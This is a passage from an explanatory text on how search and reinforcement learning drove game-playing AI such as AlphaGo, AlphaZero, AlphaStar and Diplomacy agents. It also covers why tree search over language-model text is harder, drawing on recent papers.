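for every position $s$ and the move $a$ it had played there. After a win, all of the winner's moves became slightly more likely, including the bad ones. Over more than a million games this mostly evens out, because good moves turn up in wins more often than bad moves do. After a day of such training, the new network won more than 80 per cent of its games against the pure imitator. Without looking ahead at all, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a good open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations for each move. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won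 11 per cent.

Next came a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. When Silver and colleagues trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. So they had their networks play 30 million new games and took one position from each. In each game, the imitator played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the RL network then played both sides to the end. The value network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move. Its training therefore included many positions that follow moves no sensible player would make, and a few of those moves will have been good.

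During a real game, AlphaGo combined these networks in a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves through the tree until it reaches the edge. AlphaGo evaluates the position there by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game that the fast policy plays to the end. It then adds this evaluation to the running average of every move on the path. As the tree grows, the policy network gives each legal move in a new position a prior probability. At every step of a simulation, the search takes the move with the highest value of

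$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average evaluation of move $a$ so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. $P(s,a)$ is the move's prior probability from the policy network, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, and $c$ is a constant. The second part is an exploration bonus, which is larger for moves with a higher prior. A move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it, so the search depends increasingly on the average evaluations. AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a visit count is less sensitive to a few outliers than an average is.

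AlphaGo's search worked better with priors from the network that imitated human players than with priors from the RL network, even though the RL network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while RL concentrates on the single best one. The value network, however, did better when it learned from the RL network's games than from the imitator's. AlphaGo therefore got its range of candidate moves from human examples and much of its judgement from self-play.

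Search made the program far stronger. The imitating network alone had an Elo rating of 1,517, while the complete program, running on a single machine and using the same network for its priors, had a rating of 2,890. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four, and a player with a lead this large should lose only about one game in 2,700. In October 2015 a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 a newer version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

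### How a search finds a move that people hardly ever play

Suppose the policy network gives its favourite move a prior of 0.6 and a strange move a prior of 0.0001. Suppose too that the search assumes any untried move is as good as the favourite until it has an evaluation. The two values of $Q$ are then equal and only the bonuses matter. The constant $c$ and the factor $\sqrt N$ appear in both bonuses and cancel, so the strange move gets its first try when

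$$\frac{0.6}{1+N(s,\text{favourite})}<0.0001$$

This happens after about 6,000 simulations of the favourite move. The other moves share the remaining prior probability of 0.4, and if they look as good as the favourite, they receive about 4,000 simulations in the same period, for a total of about 10,000.

The search's next steps depend heavily on the value network's first evaluation of the unfamiliar position. If $c$ is 1 and the total is 10,000, each bonus is 0.01. Suppose the strange move's evaluation is 0.1 higher than the favourite's (five percentage points in the chance of winning). The search then returns to the move immediately because, although its bonus has halved, its lead in $Q$ is far larger than either bonus. The search keeps exploring the move until good replies by the opponent bring its average down. If it finds none, the move overtakes the favourite after about 6,000 more simulations,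 and the program plays it. If the first evaluation is instead 0.1 lower, the search doesn't return to the move until it has run about four million simulations.

How widely a program searches also depends on the value it assumes for untried moves. AlphaGo Zero, a later program, gives them a $Q$ of 0, which stands for an even game. Untried moves therefore have a higher $Q$ than its best move so far when it is losing, which makes it search widely, and a lower one when it is winning, so it rarely goes beyond the moves it already rates highly.

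The prior of 0.0001 in the example is close to a real one. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee Sedol was so unconventional that commentators first took it for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of the move at one in 10,000, and an exhibit on Google Arts & Culture explains that this was AlphaGo's estimate of how likely a player was to choose it. The version that played in Seoul worked much like the one that beat Fan Hui, so this estimate was presumably close to the $P(s,a)$ its search started from.

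An imitator would hardly ever play such a move, but the same is true of most legal moves, and nearly all of those are bad. AlphaGo could pick out a good one because it had a way of evaluating moves that didn't depend on how often people played them.

Google DeepMind gives the same odds, one in 10,000, for move 37 and for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which he won, so the figure doesn't mean that move 37 was beyond human ability. Lee said of move 37, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, considers it an entirely new strategy but not true invention. For that, he would want a system that could invent a game as deep as Go.

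### Learning from its own search

AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules, the scoring method and the fact that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. A single network takes a position $s$ and returns a probability $p_a$ for each move and an estimate $v$ of the game's result. The network starts with random weights and is trained in a loop.

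The program plays games against itself and runs 1,600 simulations before every move, with the selection rule above but no quick games to the end. The search turns its visit counts into probabilities $\pi_a$, so that a move with half of the visits gets a probability of one half, and for the first thirty moves of the game the program draws its move from these. (After that it simply plays the most visited one.) When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$. The program stores every position together with the search's probabilities and the result, and training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce

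$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a\pi_a\log p_a+\kappa\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term of the loss function trains the network to predict who won. The second brings its move probabilities closer to the search's, and the third keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't memorise games. The updated network then plays 400 games against the best one so far, and if it wins more than 55 per cent of them, it generates the next 25,000 games.

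The middle term is the loss used in next-token training. If $\pi$ gives all its probability to one recorded move, the term is just $-\log p$ for that move. AlphaGo Zero's policy is therefore also trained by imitation, but it imitates the program's own search, which helps only if the search chooses better moves than the network does alone.

The search should choose better moves than the network alone because the network has to judge a position in one pass, while the search applies the same network to many later positions, where mistakes are often easier to recognise. For example, the move the network rates highest might let the opponent capture a large group of stones six moves later. The network may well miss this in the current position. Once the stones are off the board, even a weak network will give the position a low value, which the search then includes in its average for the original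 move. Late in the game, some simulations reach the end, where the rules give the exact result.

The selection rule determines how much the network learns from the search. If every move turned out equally good, the search would visit moves in proportion to their priors, so the target $\pi$ would match $p$ and the network's move probabilities would stay unchanged. If instead there are two moves with priors of 0.9 and 0.1, and the less likely one is consistently better by 0.1, a search with 1,600 simulations and $c$ equal to 1 visits the first move about 350 times and the second about 1,250 times. The better move's target is then 0.78, and training raises its probability from 0.1 towards that. The next search uses the improved network, so it looks further along the better lines and produces better targets again.

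At first, the probabilities and value estimates are noise, and the only real information is the score at the end of each game. The network learns from those scores which positions tend to win, the search uses what the network has learned, and the games improve. In the first few hours, the program went greedily after captures, as human beginners do.

In the example above, a search of 1,600 simulations would never try a move with a prior of 0.0001. During training, AlphaGo Zero therefore replaces a quarter of each prior in the current position with random noise, which is concentrated on a few moves at a time. If the strange move receives a tenth of the noise, its prior rises to about 0.025, and the search tries it after about 18 visits to the favourite. If the evaluation is bad, the search drops the move after only a few simulations. Over millions of games, the search tries almost every kind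 of move this way.

### Human games against self-play

The smaller of AlphaGo Zero's two training runs took three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours, the two programs played 100 games under the conditions of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero won all of them, using four of Google's specialised AI chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48.

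AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that match doesn't show that giving up human games was what helped. In separate tests, Silver and colleagues found that changes to the design added more than a thousand Elo points. They therefore ran a cleaner comparison, training a second network of the same design on human games from the online server. They used nearly the same loss, but trained this network to predict the moves people had made instead of the moves a search had favored. Both networks then played using the same kind of search.

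The network trained on human games was better at predicting professionals' moves, picking the move they had played in 54.3 per cent of positions, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network. It was also the stronger player at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. Predicting human moves and playing well are therefore different skills, although better prediction usually does mean better play. In the 2016 work, small gains in predicting human moves had brought large gains in strength. But past a certain point, some of what a network learns by predicting people is their mistakes.

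Silver and colleagues write that the network trained on human games was also better at predicting who had won professional games. Their data table shows the opposite, with an average squared error of 0.207 for that network and 0.177 for the self-taught one. If the table is right, the self-taught network was better at predicting the winner even though it was worse at predicting the professionals' moves.

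AlphaGo Zero's play still had much in common with human play. A network that had never been shown a human game chose the same move as professionals about half the time, and a larger, stronger version did so slightly more often, at 51.3 per cent. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variations that nobody had known. Human beginners learn early about ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. This may be because a ladder is easy to describe in words but takes many moves to play out.

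AlphaGo Zero's larger training run lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program reached an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. It also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same method but had started from human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

### Other games, and unknown rules

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaZero does not use the board's symmetry, allows for draws, and keeps almost all its settings the same across chess, shogi and Go. It also updates one network continually, without a contest to decide whether the new version is better. With 5,000 chips generating games, it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training,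 and the best program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in under two hours. In a hundred chess games against Stockfish at a minute a move, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72.

Stockfish's strength came from evaluation rules that experts had refined over decades and from searching 70 million positions per second. AlphaZero searched only 80,000 per second, but made up for the difference by spending its simulations on moves its network rated as promising. During training it found by itself all twelve of the chess openings most popular among human players, which suggests that people had already got a good deal right.

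AlphaZero's search still relies on the rules of the game to work out what position follows each move. MuZero, its successor, learns a model that predicts the information needed for the search, and searches inside that model. This made the method usable for Atari video games, where the program isn't given the rules. MuZero still has to play the real game repeatedly to learn the model and to get the result of each game. AlphaProof, which Hassabis calls the most direct descendant of AlphaGo, applies the approach to mathematical proofs.

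### What search adds and what reinforcement learning adds

The effect of search during play is easier to measure than its effect during training, because researchers can switch the search off. The AlphaGo Zero network from the longer run is rated 3,055 when it plays its most probable move without searching, over 2,100 points below its rating with search. That is still close to the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics processors. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) reports that AlphaZero loses about 1,000 points in chess without search.

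To see what RL can do without search in training, one needs a program that never had any. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, built one called QZero at the Chinese games company NetEase. Its network estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of every move, and it draws its moves at random with better ones more likely. It plays itself, stores the moves, and trains each estimate towards

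$$r-\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\left[Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\right]$$

where $r$ is the reward, which is zero until the game ends, and $s'$ is the position the opponent then faces. The sum is roughly how good that position is for the opponent, and the minus sign turns the opponent's prospects into the player's own. (The term with $\alpha$ encourages variety.) News of a win or loss passes back through the game one move at a time. QZero never compares several continuations before it moves. In early attempts the network collapsed and gave every move the same value, and Liu and Wang had to start it off by training directly on the results of finished games.

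After five months of training on seven ordinary graphics processors, QZero reached the rank of 5 dan on an online platform, which Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo points. They describe this as comparable to AlphaGo, meaning AlphaGo's network without search, which they put at about 2,200. AlphaGo's own results give 1,517 for the policy network alone. The closest figure to theirs, 2,177, is for a version that searched but didn't use the quick games. If 1,517 is the right comparison, QZero did better than they say, and clearly surpassed a network trained on human moves without seeing any human moves itself. It was still far below AlphaGo with its full search, which rated 2,890 on one machine.

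Search isn't the only possible source of better targets. The results of finished games can take a program from random play to strong amateur play, though it's unknown whether they could take it as far as AlphaGo Zero. QZero was still improving steadily when Liu and Wang tested it, and it used a tiny fraction of the hardware that DeepMind had used. Liu and Wang leave open whether a given amount of computing is more useful for search or for learning.

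Liu and Wang rate the best human professionals at about 3,600 to 3,800. Ratings from different sources are only roughly comparable, but by these figures, without search, neither QZero nor AlphaGo Zero's network beats the best professionals. The programs that went beyond human play all looked ahead while playing.

Search alone wasn't enough either, since the network trained on human games also used search and still lost to the self-taught program. RL lets one search build on the results of earlier ones. A plan might need two strange moves, each with a prior of 0.0001, with an obvious reply in between. If neither move looks better than the alternatives until both have been played, a search needs about 10,000 simulations to try the first move once and about 100 million to try the second one after it. If the first move has some merit of its own, training can raise its prior to 0.1 over many games,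 and a search then reaches the second after about 100,000 simulations. As with Simon's safe, the saving depends on some sign of progress before the plan is complete.

### Teaching the new ideas to people

A program could play new moves for reasons that no person can follow. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero that people lacked but could learn. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal activations, and searched for simple directions associated with the plans that AlphaZero's search selected. They kept a concept only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and only if teaching it to another AI system that lacked it helped that system with a task.

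The researchers made chess puzzles from each remaining concept and gave them to four grandmasters, among the best players in the world. The grandmasters first tried the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the concept, and then tried again. All four got better at finding the moves AlphaZero would have played. In one position, most players would take a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to start regrouping its pieces on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage.

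The study had only four participants, and some of their improvement could have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Still, the grandmasters improved without AlphaZero's speed, which suggests that its strength doesn't come only from calculation. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. They suspect that human players learn early which ideas belong in which positions and stop considering the rest, whereas AlphaZero never had that training. In terms of the selection rule, this would mean that experts' priors for some good moves are too low.

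Ordinary players can also learn from the programs by studying their games. Zahavy and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that links the arrival of these programs with more novelty in the decisions of human Go players, and another study that found AlphaZero's influence in the style of chess professionals. Some of that novelty may be copying, since a player can repeat a program's move that is new to human games without having a new idea. The grandmaster study is better evidence on this point, because the players had to find the moves themselves.

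### Blind spots and diverse teams

A program that plays only itself learns about the positions its own style leads to, so an opponent with different habits can take it into unfamiliar ones. The network that learned to steer from a careful driver had a similar weakness. Zahavy and colleagues cite two 2022 studies, by Timbers and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, that found superhuman Go programs vulnerable to adversarial attacks, meaning play designed to exploit their weaknesses. Human players have also found chess positions that confuse the strongest programs, and people can solve most of these positions though they are much weaker players overall.

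More search doesn't necessarily find a good move that the network underrates. If the network gives the right move a tiny prior probability and also undervalues the position it leads to, the search tries the move late, gets a poor evaluation and doesn't return to it for millions of simulations. Self-play won't correct the mistake either if neither side ever plays the move.

Zahavy and colleagues wondered whether a group of players with different styles would have fewer blind spots than a single player. They trained a version of AlphaZero called AZdb, in which one network plays as several players and an extra input specifies which one. One player is rewarded only for winning. The others also get a reward for putting their pieces on different squares from the teammate they most resemble. This extra reward falls to zero once the difference reaches a set size, so that players don't sacrifice games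 to become even more different.

The players in AZdb developed different styles. They castled on different sides, built different pawn structures and specialised in different openings. The best single player was 30 Elo points stronger than AlphaZero, and the team was 50 points stronger when the program chose among its members, a modest gain equivalent to scoring about 57 per cent in a match. The gain was clearer on difficult puzzles, where AZdb solved significantly more than AlphaZero, and more diverse teams solved more than uniform ones.

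A team's puzzle score can overstate its ability, because the most generous count gives credit if any member finds the solution, and in a real game the program isn't told which member is right. Zahavy and colleagues therefore also tested ways of choosing among the members' proposals without knowing the answer, and these often picked the correct one. Part of the benefit didn't depend on the special reward, since copies of ordinary AlphaZero that started from different random weights also solved more puzzles between them than one copy did alone.

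## Why language and the real world are harder to search than a board game

Little in AlphaZero's training loop is specific to board games. A network proposes actions, a search tries them out, and the network learns from the search's choices. In principle, the actions could be words and the goal could be a proof or the recipe for a new alloy. But researchers who applied the method to language models found it much harder to get working than it was in Go. A language model can write far more things than a Go player has moves, and Go has several other properties that make search easier and that most problems lack.

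### Counting the possible answers

Go has about $10^{360}$ possible games. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer, which is a page or two of text, has $100{,}000^{1000}$, or $10^{5000}$, possible forms.

Nearly all of these are gibberish, though, and a trained language model gives them almost no probability. A more useful count starts from the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token. If the entropy averages $H$ per token, almost all of the model's probability over $T$ tokens falls on roughly

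$$N\approx e^{HT}$$

different answers. Suppose $H$ is 0.5 nats, the nat being the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms. The model is then about as uncertain at each step as if it had 1.65 equally likely tokens to choose from, and it spreads its probability over about $10^{217}$ answers of 1,000 tokens. Imitating human text has ruled out all but one in $10^{4783}$ of the possible strings.

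Real models are in this range. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an entropy of about 0.47 for a seven-billion-parameter base model on a set of competition mathematics problems, and 0.22 for a version trained with RL. The paper doesn't state the unit. If it is nats, RL cut the number of likely 1,000-token answers from about $10^{204}$ to about $10^{96}$.

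A Go program also has a trained network, so the figure of $10^{217}$ doesn't show that text is easier than Go. If that network left four plausible moves on each of a game's 150 or so turns, there would be $4^{150}$, or about $10^{90}$, likely games. Answers to hard problems are also much longer than 1,000 tokens. But many of the $10^{217}$ answers put the same idea in different words, so there are far fewer ideas than answers.

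### A prior that guides and confines

RL on text could hardly begin without a trained model. A policy that picks tokens at random has a $10^{-50}$ chance of writing one particular ten-token sentence, so it would almost never earn a reward. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because even a random game of Go has a winner.

A pretrained model's probabilities serve as a prior, a starting assumption about which answers are worth trying. Yue and colleagues found that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get hundreds of attempts. They argue that the prior both helps and limits training. It makes rewards possible, because some of the model's attempts succeed. But nearly all the attempts are answers the prior favours, and any others will probably be invalid or nonsensical and fail. Training then makes the successful answers, which were already fairly likely, more likely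 still and the failed departures from the prior even rarer, so the policy ends up close to where it began.

AlphaGo also started from a human prior, and it still found a move that had a probability of 1 in 10,000 under that prior. Finding an unlikely idea in text is harder because an idea usually takes many tokens to state and their probabilities multiply, whereas a Go move is a single choice among 250. If a sentence needs twenty tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.01, the sentence has a probability of $10^{-40}$.

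Random noise is also less useful in language than in Go, where it gave AlphaGo Zero's search strange moves to test. After a random legal move, both sides can continue playing sensible Go. If a program replaced a quarter of all tokens with random ones, only about 0.3 per cent of twenty-token sentences would remain intact. Yue and colleagues observed a milder form of this damage when they raised the base model's sampling temperature above 1. Its answers became less coherent and its scores fell.

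Their argument describes a strong tendency but doesn't prove that a policy must stay where it started. The probabilities change during training, so a step that is too rare to sample at first can become common enough later if something rewards the steps leading up to it. They recommend better ways of exploring, and tasks in which a model acts, gets feedback and tries again over many turns.

### Choosing the unit of action

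The rules of Go define a move, but anyone who builds a search over text has to decide how much text each branch should add. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token answer with 0.5 nats of uncertainty per token, adding one token per branch makes the tree 1,000 levels deep, usually with only one or two likely branches at each level. If each branch adds a 25-token sentence, the tree is 40 levels deep, but each sentence has about 270,000 likely forms. With 256-token blocks, the tree has only four levels, and each block has about $10^{56}$ likely forms. All three trees contain the same number of complete answers, but the amount of text per branch determines how often the system can compare alternatives and how informative each comparison is.

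A search over single tokens can consider every likely branch, but most tokens don't involve a decision worth comparing, and each comparison means running a large network. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) mentions code as a case where this can be worth the computation, because one wrong character can break a program. The survey describes searching over reasoning steps, each typically a sentence or a short passage, as the most common compromise.

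With steps, however, the search can sample only a handful of the likely forms, whereas AlphaGo's search lists every legal move. Given enough simulations, AlphaGo will therefore try even a move with a prior of 0.0001. If a program samples 24 candidate sentences, a sentence with that probability has about one chance in 400 of being among them. If it isn't, the search will never try it at that point, however many simulations it runs, unless the program samples again.

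Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs, offer a more clearly defined unit called a tactic, a command such as "argue by induction on $n$". The software rejects tactics that don't apply and displays what remains to be proved, so a tactic works much like a move in a game, and AlphaProof uses tactics as its actions. However, somebody first has to translate the problem into the formal language. There are also many possible tactics, because a tactic can introduce any intermediate statement, and choosing that statement may be the whole difficulty.

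A branch can also be a revision of a complete solution or program. The system can then test every node instead of guessing how an unfinished answer will turn out. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, describe this as looking for the best node instead of the best path. Such trees are small, but each new node requires generating a full answer, and a failed test may give little indication of which part to change.

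A plan takes only a few lines, so a model can write hundreds of different ones with little compute. But the system learns whether a plan is good only by carrying it out, and a good plan can fail through poor execution. If the model can carry out a correct plan successfully one time in ten, it needs 22 attempts to have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A search that allows fewer attempts will often discard the right plan.

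The best unit also depends on where new information arrives. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained models to answer questions by looking things up, and compared trees that branch within the text with trees that branch only between complete steps of the agent. On questions that need several lookups, the average score was 22.2 with branching within the text and 36.8 with branching between steps. Branching within the text also did worse than RL without a tree.

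### Tree search over text

DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, tried to train it with a method like AlphaZero's and gave up. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the attempt. The team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps so that a search tree could branch between them. They then used Monte Carlo tree search, guided by a value model trained beforehand, to look for answers to a collection of problems. They trained both the language model and the value model on the answers they found, and repeated the process.

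There were so many possible continuations that the DeepSeek team had to limit how far each node could expand, and the search then tended to get stuck on answers that were better than similar ones but not good. The team also found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning accurately. Because the value model guides every step of the search, its errors affect everything the language model learns. In Go, the value network improved along with the player, but the team could not get the same effect in text. They still found tree search useful for answering questions with a value model that was already trained, and they warn that their failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

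DeepSeek trained R1 with plain RL on whole answers, but R1 still learned to do a kind of search within a single answer. It would try an approach, find a mistake, go back and try another. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it wrote fewer than 7,000 tokens of reasoning for simple problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. The model determines how long each step is and when to turn back. But it keeps no visit counts and has no exploration bonus, so nothing pushes it to try approaches to which it assigns a low probability.

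Later researchers traced some of the trouble to the search rule. In *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026) ran AlphaZero's search on school mathematics problems with increasing amounts of computing. They used Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and treated each sentence as an action. Accuracy fell from 56.7 per cent with a medium budget to 53.6 per cent with a large one. The search had made most of its visits to a few options it favoured early, then chosen the most visited, ignoring alternatives it had barely tried.

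Their remedy, sequential halving, divides the budget more evenly. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, for example, each candidate gets one simulation and the worse half drop out, the remaining four get two each, and the last two get four each. With this rule and a different kind of random noise, accuracy rose to 58.4 per cent at the large budget. On a puzzle of combining four numbers to make 24, the old search also did worse at the large budget, while the new one kept improving. These gains came from searching at answer time, so they don't show that a model can learn from such a search.

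Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, put tree search into training. They started from a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had already gone through 3,000 steps of RL, and each step in the search tree was up to 256 tokens long. Their first, simple version lowered the model's average on six mathematics tests from 61.70 to 60.27 per cent. They recovered most of that loss by changing how the results of finished answers were used to score earlier steps. They also had the search compare all the unfinished branches in the tree instead of working down from the root each time. When the search found no correct answer, the model learned from the wrong answer it had been most confident about.

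The final version scored 62.95 per cent after 330 GPU hours. Continuing the ordinary RL for about as long gave 61.78 per cent, and 1,883 hours gave 62.02. So search helped when more ordinary RL had nearly stopped helping, but only by about one percentage point. Wu and colleagues used search only on problems that the model solved in fewer than a quarter of its attempts, because searching every problem would have taken too much computing.

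In *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (November 2026) offer one explanation for why the gains are often so small, which is that tree search counts visits to strings rather than to ideas. The exploration bonus for a branch shrinks each time the search visits it, but two wordings of the same idea are separate branches with separate counts. After eight visits to a solution by substitution, a reworded version of it still gets the full bonus for something new, just as a solution by a different method would. They prove for a simplified setting that if every inferior idea has $m$ equivalent wordings, a search that counts wordings separately eventually loses $m$ times as much reward to those ideas as one that shares counts between wordings.

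To share counts, the search needs a way to tell that two passages are alike. Zhang and colleagues use the language model's internal activations for this. Each time the search meets a passage, a program generates a new list of random values, each +1 or −1, and trains a small extra network to predict the list from the activations. Because the values are random, the network's best guess is the average of the lists it has seen for that passage. Positive and negative values increasingly cancel in this average, so its average squared value falls from 1 after one visit to about $1/n$ after $n$ visits. The program can therefore use the guess to estimate the number of visits. Similar passages produce similar activations, so a visit to one also counts partly as a visit to the other.

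The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, in per cent, for a model with seven billion parameters.

| Training | Answers without search | Ordinary tree search | Tree search with shared counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RL | 21.6 | 27.5 | – |
| RL with ordinary tree search | 22.3 | 27.8 | – |
| RL with shared counts | 24.3 | 29.0 | 32.8 |

Ordinary tree search during training made almost no difference, which agrees with DeepSeek's experience, while sharing counts helped both in training and when answering. The estimate of similarity is still crude, correlating only weakly (0.25 to 0.36) with a separate measure of similarity in meaning. The search also had no access to the correct solutions when answering, so it rewarded whichever final answer most branches agreed on. That rule suits competition problems that the model often gets right, but it would suppress a correct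 answer that only one branch reached.

Another way around the difficulty is to search in board games, where searching is easier, and train the language model on the results. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained MuZero-like programs on board games by self-play. They turned the search records into text describing the chosen move, an alternative and the opponent's likely reply, then trained a four-billion-parameter language model on that text. The model's win rate on games it hadn't trained on rose from 15 to 45 per cent, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the training text contained no mathematics problems. The model may have learned to compare alternatives before choosing, but because it started as a base model, some of the gain may come simply from practice at reasoning step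 by step and finishing with a clear answer.

Tree search over text works, at least for small models and problems with checkable answers. Wei and colleagues find in their survey that it helps most when the finished answer can be reliably tested, as in mathematics and programming.

### StarCraft and exploration by imitation

A program that plays itself at Go also learns quickly because the game is short, the program can simulate it exactly from the rules, and its opponent is always as strong as it is. The result of a game between equals gives one bit of information, while a task that the learner completes once in a thousand attempts gives about a hundredth of a bit per attempt. Researchers learned how much these conditions matter when they moved to games that lack some of them.

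StarCraft II is a war game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time, seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe DeepMind's AlphaStar, which they built to play the game. They estimate that there are about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, and a game takes thousands of steps.

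Random variation is a poor way to discover strategies in such a game. To attack with advanced flying units, a player has to collect the right resources, put up several buildings in the right order, produce the units and then use them well. A player who does only half of this has wasted resources and usually loses, so a program that learns from wins and losses learns to avoid the first steps. Self-play alone can also cycle, with each new strategy beating the last one but losing to an older one.

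AlphaStar therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded human games, which gave it examples of complete strategies that RL could then improve. Imitation alone placed it above 84 per cent of ranked players. During RL, the team penalised it for playing too differently from the version trained only by imitation, and sometimes rewarded it for following the building order of a particular human game. They also trained it against a league of past versions and specialist opponents. The final system ranked above 99.8 per cent of players.

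Imitation isn't the only remedy. OpenAI's program for Dota 2, a team battle game of similar length, used no human games and beat the world champions in 2019, as Berner, Brockman and colleagues report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It trained for ten months and still relied on human knowledge, because its developers designed rewards for many small signs of progress. In StarCraft, later DeepMind work relied even more on recorded play. For *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), Mathieu and colleagues trained agents entirely on human games, with no new matches during training, and the best agent beat AlphaStar's original imitator in 90 per cent of games.

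### Minecraft and long tasks

Minecraft has no opponent. Players explore a world of blocks, and to get a diamond they must make tools of wood, then stone, then iron. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI set out to train a model to make a diamond pickaxe using mouse and keyboard, which takes a skilled person more than twenty minutes and about 24,000 actions.

The internet has plenty of Minecraft videos, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. Researchers paid people to play about 2,000 hours with their key presses recorded, and trained a network to infer the actions from the video. They used this network to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained an agent to imitate the labelled actions. After further training with RL, the agent made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute games. RL starting from a randomly initialised network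 earned almost no reward, even though the researchers rewarded every intermediate item.

A year later, Hafner and colleagues' agent DreamerV3 found diamonds without learning from human play, though in fewer than one game in a hundred. It learns a model of the game from its own experience and improves its policy on sequences that the model generates. Like the OpenAI agent, it earned rewards for milestones on the way, twelve in all. It also had an advantage over the OpenAI agent, since blocks broke faster than in the normal game. (An agent acting at random rarely holds a key down long enough to break one.) The rewards and the faster breaking both shorten the stretches in which the agent can't tell whether it is making progress.

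Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap present in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), went back to human data so that the agent could train without playing the real game. It learns a model of Minecraft from recorded human play, imitates the players, and then practises inside the model. It was the first agent to reach diamonds this way using ordinary mouse and keyboard control, though again in under one per cent of games. Training this way is useful for robots and laboratory work, where, unlike in Go, practice in the real environment can be too slow or too dangerous.

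### Diplomacy and opponents with different habits

Diplomacy has an exact simulator and fairly short games, so it isolates the difficulty that opponents add to search. Seven players write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. Nobody can win without help from other players. A turn can have more than $10^{20}$ combinations of orders.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin and colleagues at Facebook (now Meta) trained an agent by self-play, without any human games. It played a two-player version better than the best humans. In the full game without negotiation, its play was incompatible with that of agents trained on human data, and it did badly among them.

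The difference arises because a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss has a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, and self-play can approach it without knowing who the opponent will be. With seven players, there are many stable ways to play, and how well each works depends on which one the others use. The self-taught agent had learned conventions that worked among copies of itself, much as drivers who have only met each other can learn to keep left and then cause an accident in France.

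The next agents kept a link to human play. For *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), Bakhtin and colleagues had the program choose moves in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\cdot e^{\,Q(a)/\lambda}$$

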